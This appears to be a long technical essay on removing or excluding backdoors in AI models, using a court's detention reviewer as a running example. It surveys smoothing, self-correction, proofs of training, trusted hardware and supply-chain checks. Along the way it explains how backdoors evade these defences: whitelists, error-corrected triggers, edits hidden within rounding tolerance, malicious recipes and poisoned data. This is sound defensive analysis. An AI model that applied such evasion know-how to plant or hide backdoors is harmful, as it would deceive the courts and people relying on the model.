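A defender who can't detect a backdoor or recognise its trigger may still be able to stop it from working. Fine-tuning is the obvious method, but a signature circuit can survive it. Cryptographers have studied defences that leave the suspect model unchanged and combine its answers to several altered versions of each input. The proofs for these defences hold even if a hostile supplier designed the model.

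### Averaging over noisy copies

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence based on randomised smoothing, a technique that other researchers had developed against adversarial examples. Suppose the detention reviewer gives each order x a score h(x) between −1 ("refuse") and 1 ("approve"). The court adds random noise to the order many times, runs the reviewer on every noisy copy and uses the average score:

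h̃(x) = average of h(x + t)

Each entry of the noise t is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. About 1,100 copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability, however long the order is.

The first part of the guarantee is that small changes to an order can't move the averaged score much:

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (3.85/σ) × (distance between x and x′)

Two nearby orders have almost the same collection of noisy copies, so their average scores must be close. This holds for every reviewer with scores in the given range, however maliciously someone designed it. Averaging also adds at most 2Lσ√d to the reviewer's average error, if the true answers change by at most L per unit of distance and an order consists of d numbers.

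To choose σ, the court needs an upper bound on the trigger's length. If σ is about 15 times that length, the trigger can move the score by at most 1/4. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the reviewer less accurate.

The accuracy bound is too weak to help with a realistic order. Take a scanned page with a million pixel values between 0 and 1, and a trigger of length 1. The bound guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if any page that should get a clear "refuse" is more than 600,000 away from any page that should get a clear "approve", but no two pages are more than 1,000 apart. The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the noise always pointed in the direction in which the true answers change fastest. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a user can measure the averaged model's accuracy instead, since the protection against small triggers doesn't depend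 on the true answers.

An attacker who knows σ can defeat the defence by using a larger trigger. The signature backdoor can also encode the signature with an error-correcting code, whose redundancy lets the circuit recover it despite the noise. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the reviewer useless on ordinary orders. Keeping σ secret wouldn't help if the attacker can guess roughly how much noise the reviewer tolerates, and whoever trained it probably can.

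### A secret whitelist

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates another weakness of smoothing. In its example, the American tax authority uses a model that is 90% accurate to screen tax returns, and a human auditor examines only the returns that the model flags. Eve, the outside company that supplies the model, might sell tax evaders small changes that get their returns approved, like the firm in the loan example. But Eve might also build in a secret whitelist of people whose returns the model never flags.

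The people on the whitelist don't have to alter anything. If the court averages the model's scores over slightly changed versions of a favoured person's return, every version still comes from that person, so the model passes them all. The averaged score is smooth around that return, but wrong. An attacker can corrupt all the answers in a small region around a chosen input without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. A model that reviews detentions could likewise always approve the detention of people on a list, and smoothing would not protect them.

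The defender therefore needs to ask about inputs far from the one in dispute. For some mathematical functions, the answer for one input follows from the answers for distant inputs, although the answer for one taxpayer doesn't usually follow from the answers for unrelated taxpayers.

### Adding numbers with an unreliable program

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so that with n = 100 the count returns to 0 after 99. P gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

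P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

With x = 37, y = 45 and u = 81, the two inner answers should be 18 and 64. Their sum is 82, which equals 37 + 45 because the random number cancels out.

Each of the three calls fails with probability 15%, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 45%. One run is therefore right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats the calculation with fresh values of u and takes the majority answer, without needing to learn which inputs P gets wrong. When n is large, 1,001 runs bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a thousand.

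However, a hostile supplier wouldn't spread the errors at random. If P were wrong whenever its first number was 37, only 1% of inputs would be affected when n = 100, but P(37, +, u) would be wrong for every u. To be safe against such a supplier, each question, taken by itself, must look like a random draw from the whole population of inputs. The supplier can't make many of those answers wrong without visibly lowering the model's accuracy.

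Functions that allow this are called randomly self-reducible. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept to a 1984 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who used it to show that if some instances of a problem are hard, typical ones are too. Formally, f is randomly self-reducible if one can compute f(x) from the values f(u₁), …, f(uₖ), where each uᵢ is uniformly random on its own. The uᵢ must be related to one another, because together they have to determine f(x).

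### What counts as a clean model

A removal method needs a definition of success that doesn't refer to any particular backdoor. Many different models are accurate enough for a customer to accept, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count any hostile choice among them as a backdoor, including a whitelist with no trigger.

Their removal method can query the supplied model f and draw correctly labelled cases from the population D. For each D, there must be a fixed "ideal" distribution of clean models. The method is secure if, for every supplied f whose error is at most ε₀, its output satisfies two conditions:

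- its distribution is within a negligible distance of the ideal one;
- its error is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The ideal distribution depends on D but not on f, so the court would end up with essentially the same reviewer whether the contractor was honest or corrupt. Differential privacy, a standard way to protect people whose records are in a database, similarly relies on the published result being almost the same without any one person's data.

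Under this definition, the cleaned reviewer may still make mistakes on some orders, but the contractor has no control over which ones. Removal must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the court could discard the contractor's model and train a new one.

This setting is closer to the detention case than the game in which chance picks the trigger, because the attacker chooses the model, the order and everything else except the true answers.

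### Cleaning a whole model

A global method returns a complete clean model. The one that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct works when inputs are uniformly random strings of n values, each +1 or −1, and the true answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of the input values. For example, let x₁ = 1 mean that the warrant is valid and x₂ = 1 that the right judge signed it. The rule "approve only if both hold" is then

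f(x) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

which equals 1 when both values are 1 and −1 otherwise. A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size, so this rule is ½-heavy. The method has three steps:

1. Query the supplied model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which efficiently lists all the products that have large weights.
2. Estimate the weight of each listed product from fresh, correctly labelled cases.
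3. Add up the weighted products to get the clean model.

The supplied model affects only the list. If it is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in the true rule. A weight that is at least τ in the true rule is then above 2τ/3 in the supplied model, and one that is zero in the true rule is below τ/3, so a cutoff between these values gives the same list for every model this accurate. In the warrant example, a secret 128-bit mark elsewhere in the order would hardly change any weight, so the mark would not affect the clean model, which would depend only on x₁ and x₂.

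For yes-or-no answers, the proof requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². With two conditions, the supplied model may be wrong on at most 1 input in 576. With ten conditions that must all hold, the limit is about 1 in 38 million, a far lower error rate than anyone would expect of a detention reviewer.

The class of heavy functions still includes some useful rules, such as those that depend on only a few input variables and shallow decision trees. If the number of relevant variables or the depth of the tree is at most log₂ n, where n is the total number of input variables, the method runs in polynomial time. The standard way to learn such rules from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists for learning them this way. Access to even a suspect model can therefore save a lot of computation, because the defender can choose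 which inputs to test it on.

### Cleaning one answer at a time

A local method takes a single case and returns only the answer that a clean model would give. Suppose a model uses n numerical facts to predict how many days the law allows someone to be held, and the true answers are close to a linear formula. To clean the answer for a case x*, the court would:

1. draw a random case x;
2. draw a second case x′ on the straight line that runs from x* through x;
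3. ask the model about x and x′, then extend the line through the two answers back to x*;
4. repeat this many times and take the median.

The second draw favours values of x′ farther from x*, by exactly the amount that makes x′ uniformly random on its own. Picking x′ evenly along the line would put too many points near x*, because in many dimensions almost all of the space lies far from it. Adding the answers for u and x* − u would be simpler, but it fails here because x* − u isn't uniformly random and may not even be a possible case.

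The number of questions doesn't depend on n, and the court needs no newly labelled cases, whereas learning the formula from scratch would take about n of them. But x and x′ tend to be close together and far from x*, so small errors in the two answers become large ones when the line is extended. The theorem allows for errors growing by a factor of 20n. With 100 facts, the model must be accurate to within about 7 minutes on 99% of cases for the answer to be reliable to within 10 days. The supplier can still control where the answer falls inside that 10-day margin.

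An improved version uses some correctly labelled cases to estimate the supplier's bias and subtract it. The answers are then right on average for every case, and errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9. This version also assumes that any noise in the true answers is harmless and independent of the case.

If the true answers follow a polynomial of degree k instead of a straight line, the court asks about k + 1 random cases on a line through x* and fits a curve. The error growth is then much worse, and with 100 facts and degree 2, the constants in the proof allow errors to grow by a factor of about four billion. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, in a closely related setting, growth by some power of n is unavoidable, and that this power increases with the degree.

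All these methods use only the model's answers, so they would work equally well against a signature circuit, an obfuscated network or a backdoor that no one could detect even with unlimited computation, provided the true answers have the required structure.

### Why the true answers need structure

Accepting only networks of a certain design wouldn't prevent a backdoor, because the supplier chooses the model and could give it any regular appearance the court asked for while corrupting a few answers. Since the supplier doesn't choose what the right answers are, the security proofs assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate, which the court can check on a random sample.

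No method can work for every population. Suppose a coin toss decides the correct answer for each possible input. Even a million other answers would then give no information about the answer for a given input, and the model's own answer can't be relied on because the supplier may have corrupted it.

A more general argument comes from a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009. If a learning method must work for every distribution of inputs, letting it request answers for inputs it chooses makes it essentially no more efficient. This is because a learner can collect a large random sample, treat it as the whole population and look up the answer to any question about it. Now suppose the supplied model always gives the correct answer. Removing backdoors from it then amounts to learning the true rule by querying the model, so a removal method that worked for every distribution would be no more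 efficient than training a new model. The positive results avoid this obstacle by fixing the distribution of inputs in advance.

### Could random cases settle a detention order?

No one yet knows whether real decisions about rights have a usable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues don't know whether any broad class of real-world data does. Software can search for such structure in mathematical functions. Erata and colleagues found random self-reductions for 64 of 80 functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. They note that failing to find a reduction doesn't prove that none exists. Unlike a detention law, though, all their functions have exact formulas.

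The global method might work for detention decisions if officials first turned each file into a form with 20 yes-or-no findings. Many detention rules are lists of conditions, such as a valid warrant, a competent authority and an unexpired time limit, so the final decision might then be a shallow decision tree, which is the kind of rule the method handles. But there are only about a million ways to fill in such a form, so a court could write the rule as ordinary code without training a model. The hard part would be reading the file and making the findings, and a hidden exception could be in that step instead.

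The law also treats many details as irrelevant, such as the detainee's name, their birthplace and the layout of the page. A clerk could randomise these in the same way as the case number, which would disable a whitelist of names. This is only a partial solution, because the facts that must stay in the file may still identify the person, for example if only one opposition leader was arrested at a particular rally.

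The proofs also depend on drawing uniformly random inputs, but a random string of characters wouldn't be a detention order. Even random combinations of findings would produce impossible cases, such as a six-year-old army officer, for which there may be no right answer. It also isn't clear what it would mean to add two detention cases together or draw a line between them. Judges do compare a case with similar ones, but that is closer to smoothing, which a supplier can defeat by corrupting a whole neighbourhood of similar cases.

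A method that guarantees accuracy only on average may also remove rare but lawful exceptions, since these, like backdoors, are small departures from the main pattern. If diplomatic immunity made 1 order in 100,000 unlawful, for example, the method might remove that rule. This could be a serious loss in a system that protects rights, because the people who most need protection often have unusual cases.

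The assumption that the supplier can't influence the true answers is also doubtful when the government is the suspected attacker. A ministry that chooses which past decisions count as correct, or pressures the judges who made them, can put its exception into the labels, and the removal method would then preserve it.

Some parts of a detention decision have the structure that self-correction needs. We can check whether someone has been held for longer than the law allows by subtracting dates, although a few lines of code would do this more simply than a self-correcting AI model. It is much harder to decide whether the evidence justifies suspecting a particular person, and it is difficult to see how the right answers about randomly chosen other people could determine that.

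## Verifying how the model was trained

An honest contractor and one who chose the random numbers to suit a secret key could deliver exactly the same weights. A record of the training could distinguish the two contractors because it contains facts that the weights don't determine, such as who drew the starting numbers, which data the program read, and whether anyone edited the network during training.

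The court also has to connect the record to the delivered file. Software companies let customers check a download by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file. Nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that this isn't enough for AI. A matching hash shows that the weights haven't changed since the hash was published, but not how they were produced.

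A proof of training is evidence that lets a verifier check whether a model's weights came from a stated procedure, data and randomness. The verifier can rerun the training, check a cryptographic proof of it, or rely on a chip that signs a record of it.

### Who draws the random numbers

A backdoor can enter through the starting weights alone, so a proof of training also has to cover the random numbers used to generate those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure these numbers.

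The verifier can supply the random numbers for training as part of the input. This stops the contractor from choosing them, but lets whoever runs the court's laboratory choose them instead. The laboratory can give up most of that power by supplying only a short seed, which a public algorithm expands into all the random numbers that training needs.

Alternatively, the trainer can draw the numbers and prove that they couldn't control which numbers came out. For example, they could generate the numbers by hashing a value that they fixed in advance, because nobody knows how to choose the input of a good hash function so that the output contains a planted vector. Showing that the numbers look right isn't enough, since a Gaussian first layer with a planted vector has almost the same distribution as one without it.

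Several parties can also generate the numbers together, using a coin-flipping protocol of the kind Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. Suppose the court, the bar association and the contractor each choose a random string:

1. Each party publishes a commitment to its string. This works like a sealed envelope, because nobody else can read the string yet and the party can no longer change it.
2. Once all the commitments are public, each party reveals its string.
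3. They add the strings bit by bit, without carrying, and use the result as the seed.

If at least one party chose its string at random and kept it secret, the seed is random, whatever the others did. A party that sees the other strings first could refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the result, so the rules need a penalty for refusing. But retries would hardly help someone who wants a secret direction, because in the Fourier features network that Collins and colleagues built, the chance that 1,200 honestly sampled vectors would all fit a given key to within a thousandth is about 10⁻³²⁰⁰.

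The parties should draw the seed only after the contractor has committed to the recipe and the data, so that the contractor can't tailor either one to particular starting weights. A contractor who already knew the seed could compute those weights. The recipe might then add a fixed table of numbers to them, supposedly for stability, that gives these particular weights a secret direction. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes similar attacks through the data. Someone who knows the current weights can push them in a chosen direction by inventing training examples or reordering genuine ones.

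### Rerunning the training

The most direct way to verify a training run is to replay it. The trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the declared steps and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Choi and colleagues built on this idea in 2023. In their protocol, the trainer computes the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

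Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, and ∘ joins strings. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed completely, so a trainer can't substitute a false dataset after the run and still account for the checkpoints.

This needs no outside party, but unlike a jointly drawn seed, it lets the trainer compute many seeds before settling on one. Changing the number r alone gives about 4.3 billion seeds, and trivial edits to the data give many more. The trainer could then select for any useful property that occurs once in a billion tries, though this isn't nearly enough tries to find a secret direction by luck.

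Choi and colleagues tested their protocol on a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a short time, a model predicts its most recent training data especially well, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint does this for the examples that supposedly came just before it. If the verifier tests 1% of the examples, these checks take 1.3% as much computation as the training.

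This test can show that a trainer skipped some of the declared data, but it can't reveal undeclared data because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. A replay can reveal it, but only in the segments that the verifier reruns. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect backdoors inserted through a little extra data or small changes to the weights.

A verifier who replays the training can still miss small changes, because the results rarely match exactly even when the developer is honest. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, and an attacker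 can hide an edit within that tolerance.

### A run that anyone can repeat exactly

In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn (September 2026) present a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Anyone can repeat its training bit for bit on different kinds of hardware, so checking the training does not require the tolerance.

Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip and follows a single set of rounding rules. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the machines divide the work. The order of the data doesn't depend on that division either. The researchers published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and the weights after every 100 steps.

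The run processed 400 billion tokens on 48 Nvidia H100 chips and took 29.5 days. It was about five times slower than ordinary optimised training. Partly because training was so slow, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It averaged 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo.

An auditor can check any single step on an ordinary computer. Replaying the whole run would take one machine far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers check different steps. But a contractor needs only one unchecked step to write a signature circuit into the weights. A court could avoid this risk by replaying everything itself, using the saved checkpoints to replay many segments at once. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, the whole run would take about 110 days on eight H100s or nine days on a hundred.

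Repeating the run on other makers' processors also protects against tampered chips. If the contractor's chips had altered the training, the repeat would give a different result unless someone had corrupted those processors in the same way.

The library that does the arithmetic is proprietary. If it contained a hidden flaw, the original run and every replay would share it, so a court would want someone else to write a second version of the library and confirm that the results match. The seed was 42, a number programmers often pick as a joke. The choice was probably innocent, but it doesn't meet the condition that the developers fix the recipe before anyone draws the seed.

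### Checking only some of the steps

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the verification work to the trainer. A monitoring program runs on the trainer's machines and writes a signed entry for each update. The entry contains fingerprints of the data, the weights, and the other numbers that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next. After recording the result, the program repeats the update with 1% probability and compares the two results. The verifier needs the full starting state but can check the finished record on an ordinary processor.

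The program multiplies each weight matrix by a few fixed random vectors and hashes the results, which makes fingerprinting the weights fast enough. Changing even a few weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so a trainer can't easily make a small undetected edit between two recorded updates.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. With the system, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, though they measured this over only 100 million tokens. The system almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

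Those tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. If someone falsifies k updates, the chance that the program repeats none of them is 0.99ᵏ. That is about 5% for 300 false updates, but 99% for a single one. The system therefore works well against an attacker who has to change many updates, but badly against one who writes a circuit into the weights in one update. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false update, the program would have to repeat 95% of all updates.

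The verifier also has to trust the monitoring program. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes strong cryptographic protection for it. To save time, their actual system uses informally obfuscated code instead, which they assume the trainer can't copy or alter.

The trainer may also keep the training function secret and reveal only its hash. This is a reasonable compromise for Liu and Sharma's main purpose, which is to make research claims more trustworthy. But a court would have to read the function, because a contractor could put the exception there. Limiting the function's length, as their proof does, wouldn't prevent this, since the verification key of a common signature scheme takes only 32 bytes.

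In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) keep ordinary arithmetic and measure how much tolerance it needs. They repeat honest training on different chips, record how much the gradients vary, and reject any training segment whose gradients differ by more than that. A committee replays randomly chosen segments, which adds 14.3% to the computation required. None of the five kinds of attack they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance.

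But this method covers only deviations that noticeably change the gradients, and it assumes that most committee members are honest. It also relies on the trainer paying a deposit, which they lose if the committee catches them cheating. The deposit has to exceed what the trainer gains from cheating, and it is hard to put a price on what a government would gain from detaining a rival.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

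With a zero-knowledge proof, a contractor could convince a court that it had followed the declared procedure without showing anyone the weights or the data. The contractor first commits to the weights and data. It then expresses the computation as a large system of equations and proves that the committed numbers satisfy them. The proof establishes only the relation that these equations describe.

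The strongest relation covers the whole run:

W = T(W₀, D, r)

where W is the finished set of weights, T the declared training algorithm, W₀ the starting weights, D the committed data and r the other random numbers. To exclude planted starting weights, the statement also has to specify how someone drew W₀.

Early systems of this kind handled only small models. *zkDL* (2023) showed how to use graphics chips to prove individual updates in under a second each for a network with 10 million weights. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, combines the updates into one short proof for the whole run. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey whose later versions cover Kaizen, explains that, at each step, the trainer proves both that the latest update is correct and that a valid proof exists for the previous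 one.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each update for a version of the image network VGG-11 with about 10 million weights. At that rate, proving as many updates as the Open-1B run had would take 2.3 years, even though this network is 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

For language models, researchers have therefore concentrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. It leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs that the trainer carried out each step of this fine-tuning correctly, including calculating the gradients and updating the add-on.

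*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for proving that a released model came from a public base model through a declared LoRA procedure on a committed dataset. The reported proving time is 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The final proof takes less than a fifth of a second to check. The paper cites a surprising amount of unrelated work, such as research on Wi-Fi sensing, and it would be wise to wait for a replication before relying on its figures.

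Both relations take the base model as given. If it already had a backdoor, the contractor could fine-tune it honestly, produce a valid proof and deliver a backdoored reviewer.

Liang and colleagues can handle much larger models because they prove much less. The contractor first commits to the weights θ, and the auditor then chooses some texts S. The contractor proves that

v = L(f(θ, S))

where f is the network, L is a measure of error called the loss, and v is the result. For the main operations of the network, this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a secret model is as accurate as its developer claims.

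The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the relation doesn't involve the training steps. The same weights have the same loss whether the declared steps produced them, someone edited them afterwards, or the contractor stole them from a competitor. A reviewer with a signature backdoor would have the same loss as its clean original, unless one of the auditor's texts carried a valid signature.

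Other proofs cover a single property of the training run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one for differentially private training, in which the trainer shows that they capped each example's influence and added the declared amount of noise. Such training could help against data poisoning because it limits how much a few bad examples can change the model. But Liang and colleagues report that these proofs can take on the order of 100 hours even for a standard set of small photographs.

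A court has a particular reason to be careful with zero-knowledge proofs, because they can hide the training data, which may contain the exception. A proof that the contractor trained faithfully on secret data would be valid even if the data contained hundreds of marked orders, so inspectors need to see the data behind the commitment. The training procedure is easier to examine. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, these proofs don't hide it, because it is part of the public statement that the verifier checks.

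There is also a small technical gap, because existing systems prove a rounded version of the calculation, as Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. Liang and colleagues, for instance, use a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. A court should therefore install the rounded model that the proof covers, not the supposedly equivalent original.

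### Chips that sign a record of the training

Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip hashes the program and uses a built-in key to sign a statement about what it ran. For a training run, the statement could link the hashes of the program, data and seed to the hash of the finished weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that Nvidia offers such a feature on its AI chips. This method takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof because the chip only has to run the training and sign the result.

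The verifier then has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could sign records of training runs that never happened. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the AI chips of 2024 could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Su and colleagues consider attestation useful but incomplete, because researchers keep finding ways to attack protected programs through hardware shared with other programs. A detention reviewer has more reason for concern, since the suspected state might own the data centre and could tamper with the chips undisturbed for months.

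Scher and Thiergart describe a more robust design, in which a separate secure processor takes snapshots of the AI chip's memory so that a verifier can compare them with the declared work. An enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They also suggest rerunning part of the work in a data centre that all sides trust. Rerunning doesn't depend on the contractor's hardware, so a court that can afford it should prefer it and use attestation only for runs that are too large to repeat.

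### Which backdoors each condition excludes

In what the table calls a complete replay, a verifier checks every step from the random start to the delivered file, either by rerunning the steps or by checking a proof of the full relation. "Honest randomness" means that the contractor could not steer the random numbers and learned the seed only after fixing the recipe and data.

| Backdoor | Complete replay | Honest randomness |
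|---|---|---|
| Signature or checksum circuit in the weights | Excludes it | No effect |
| Secret direction in Fourier or ReLU features | No effect | Excludes it |
| Planted vector in a Gaussian first layer | No effect | Excludes it |
| Direction added or strengthened after training | Excludes it | No effect |
| Check hidden by obfuscation | Excludes it if the replay covers the obfuscation | No effect |
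| Poisoned data | No effect | No effect |
| Malicious recipe | No effect | Stops only recipes tailored to one seed |

Replay rules out an added signature circuit because the declared steps would not have produced it. The mismatch appears at the step where the contractor inserted the circuit, which could be any of them, so the verifier has to check every step. The same applies to the circuits that Draguns and colleagues edit directly into a transformer.

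Only drawing the starting weights honestly at random keeps a backdoor out of them, and the court still needs a replay to confirm that the contractor used the agreed seed. Even an honestly drawn Gaussian first layer fails to distinguish some pairs of inputs, but nobody knows any of those pairs.

For the image classifiers, the attackers alter the weights after training, so replaying the training and comparing the result with the delivered file will expose the change. A contractor could declare the added noise as part of the training recipe. The court would then have to supply the random numbers for the noise as well, or refuse the recipe.

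If the contractor obfuscates the model, the verifier has to repeat the obfuscation with the same random numbers, which requires seeing the unobfuscated network.

Neither condition rules out poisoned data, because a replay reproduces their effects. The replay does establish exactly which data the contractor used, and if the recipe is also clean, the court can conclude from Kaneko's lemma that enough labelled examples would reveal the trigger rule. Similarly, Allen and colleagues note that secure hardware can certify that data came from a particular source but not that they are correct.

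People can check a small dataset. Lawyers spending ten minutes on each of the 50,000 labelled orders in the earlier example would need about five person-years. They wouldn't need to notice the mark, since an unlawful order labelled "approve" is suspicious by itself. But researchers have also built poisoning attacks in which every label is correct, and this review would miss those. No group of lawyers could read the 332 million documents in the Open-1B dataset, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

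### When the contractor also supplies the expertise

Goldwasser and colleagues consider verified training most suitable when the contractor supplies only computing power. They consider the problem much harder when the client also relies on the contractor's expertise, and they leave that case open. A government that commissions a detention reviewer will probably need both the contractor's computing power and its expertise.

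A malicious recipe could specify a network with the check already built in, or include a data-cleaning script that quietly adds marked examples. A complete replay would only confirm that the contractor followed the recipe. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an inspector can work out what a training script does by reading it, which isn't possible with weights. Verified training thus replaces a search through billions of weights with a review of ordinary code, which is difficult but familiar work.

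Reviewers should be especially suspicious of long, unexplained constants, because a key looks like a list of random digits. They could require the contractor to derive every such constant from a public formula.

The base model is usually by far the largest unexplained constant. Su and colleagues note that organisations typically adapt an existing model because training one from scratch is impractical. The recipe then includes billions of numbers from somebody else's training run, which could contain any of the backdoors in the table. To exclude these, the replay has to start from the base model's random initial weights. Donaghy and colleagues say that theirs is the first language model to allow this, but it is small and weaker than other models of its size. For now, a court that insists on a fully verified training history will have to accept a much less capable reviewer.

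A government could make collusion harder by having one team write the recipe, another prepare the data, and a third run the training after several parties had drawn the seed. Some people would also have to know about a malicious recipe. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective at checking claims about AI development. For this problem, they may help more than further mathematics.

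### Tampering outside the weights

Even an honestly trained reviewer needs other software to run. One program opens the order, another converts it into numbers for the network, and another reports the answer. Any of them could check the order for a digital signature and, if it found one, return "approve" without consulting the network. Such a backdoor requires no machine learning, and no evidence about the weights or the training would reveal it.

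There is a lot of software to check. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects commonly used to build and run AI systems. Together, the projects depend on 11,508 software packages, with about 392 million lines of code. Attackers have already exploited this. In 2024, researchers found hidden malicious code in about a hundred models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The code ran on any computer that loaded the models. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised component to publish a version of LiteLLM, an AI software package, that stole passwords and keys.

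The hardware that runs the reviewer could also respond to a secret pattern. If the reviewer's arithmetic must give identical results on all hardware, a court can check for this by rerunning any past order through the certified weights on different chips, with separately written software, and comparing the answers. A mismatch would show that something other than the certified weights had affected the decision, such as a different model that a contractor had later substituted. The court would have to start from the original document and read it with a different program, because a shared program could give both systems the same false text.

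## What a certificate for a rights-enforcing AI could state

Before certifying the detention reviewer, a court can test it, study its weights, check how the contractor trained it, or limit what an exception could do once the reviewer is in use. Each method would support a different certificate, and the certificate's value depends on the kind of backdoor the court is worried about.

### The backdoors side by side

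| Backdoor | Inspector's access, and what remains infeasible | Models covered | Assumption | Can outsiders reuse a leaked trigger? | What still works against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit | Answers only: detecting it. All weights: finding a trigger | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | No, except by resubmitting the same order | Searching the weights for the circuit, replaying the training, leaving no room for a signature |
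| Secret direction in Fourier features | All weights and training randomness: detecting it | Networks with one random layer of cosines | Worst-case lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Yes, if they also have the original order | Drawing the starting weights jointly |
| Secret direction in ReLU features | All weights: detecting it | Networks with one random layer of ReLUs | The planted clique problem is hard | Yes, if they also have the original order | Drawing the starting weights jointly |
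| Obfuscated model | All weights: detecting it | Any model, if honest developers obfuscate theirs too | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist | No for classifiers, yes for language models | Refusing obfuscated models |
| Planted vector in a Gaussian first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power: doing much better than guessing | Embedding networks that roughly preserve distances | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems for keeping outsiders from using it | Yes, if they also have the original file | Drawing the first layer jointly |
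| Poisoned training data | All weights: no theorem protects it | Any model trained on the data | None | Often, and enough labelled examples reveal the rule | Reading the data, learning the rule, scanning for known kinds |

The detention reviewer would probably be a transformer that a contractor trained in the ordinary way and delivered without obfuscation. None of the proofs of white-box undetectability covers such a model.

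### Two misreadings of the theorems

The theorems prove that someone who controls a particular part of the process could plant a backdoor. They don't show that any model in use has one, or how many people have tried to plant one. If a court thought there was a 2% chance that its reviewer had a backdoor, the theorems give it no new evidence against the contractor, but they are a reason not to lower that estimate much after a clean inspection.

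The theorems also don't show that every scanner fails. The hardness of lattice problems doesn't hide a backdoor that someone plants by poisoning the training data with a fixed phrase. A scanner can be useful if it catches the backdoors that people actually plant, and Microsoft's scanner caught most of the simple ones in its trials.

The theorems rule out a general guarantee. If a backdoor is computationally undetectable from the weights, no fast test of the weights is noticeably better than a coin toss at detecting it, although the same test might do very well against other backdoors. Nobody has proved that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists for an ordinary transformer, or found a test that provably detects every backdoor in one.

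### "It passed our tests"

A certificate based on testing can put an upper bound on how often the reviewer makes mistakes on ordinary orders. If the reviewer correctly decides 30,000 orders drawn at random, the court can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 such orders wrong. In a country that issues 10,000 orders a year, that is less than one mistake a year on average. But the certificate can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is too rare to appear in the random sample.

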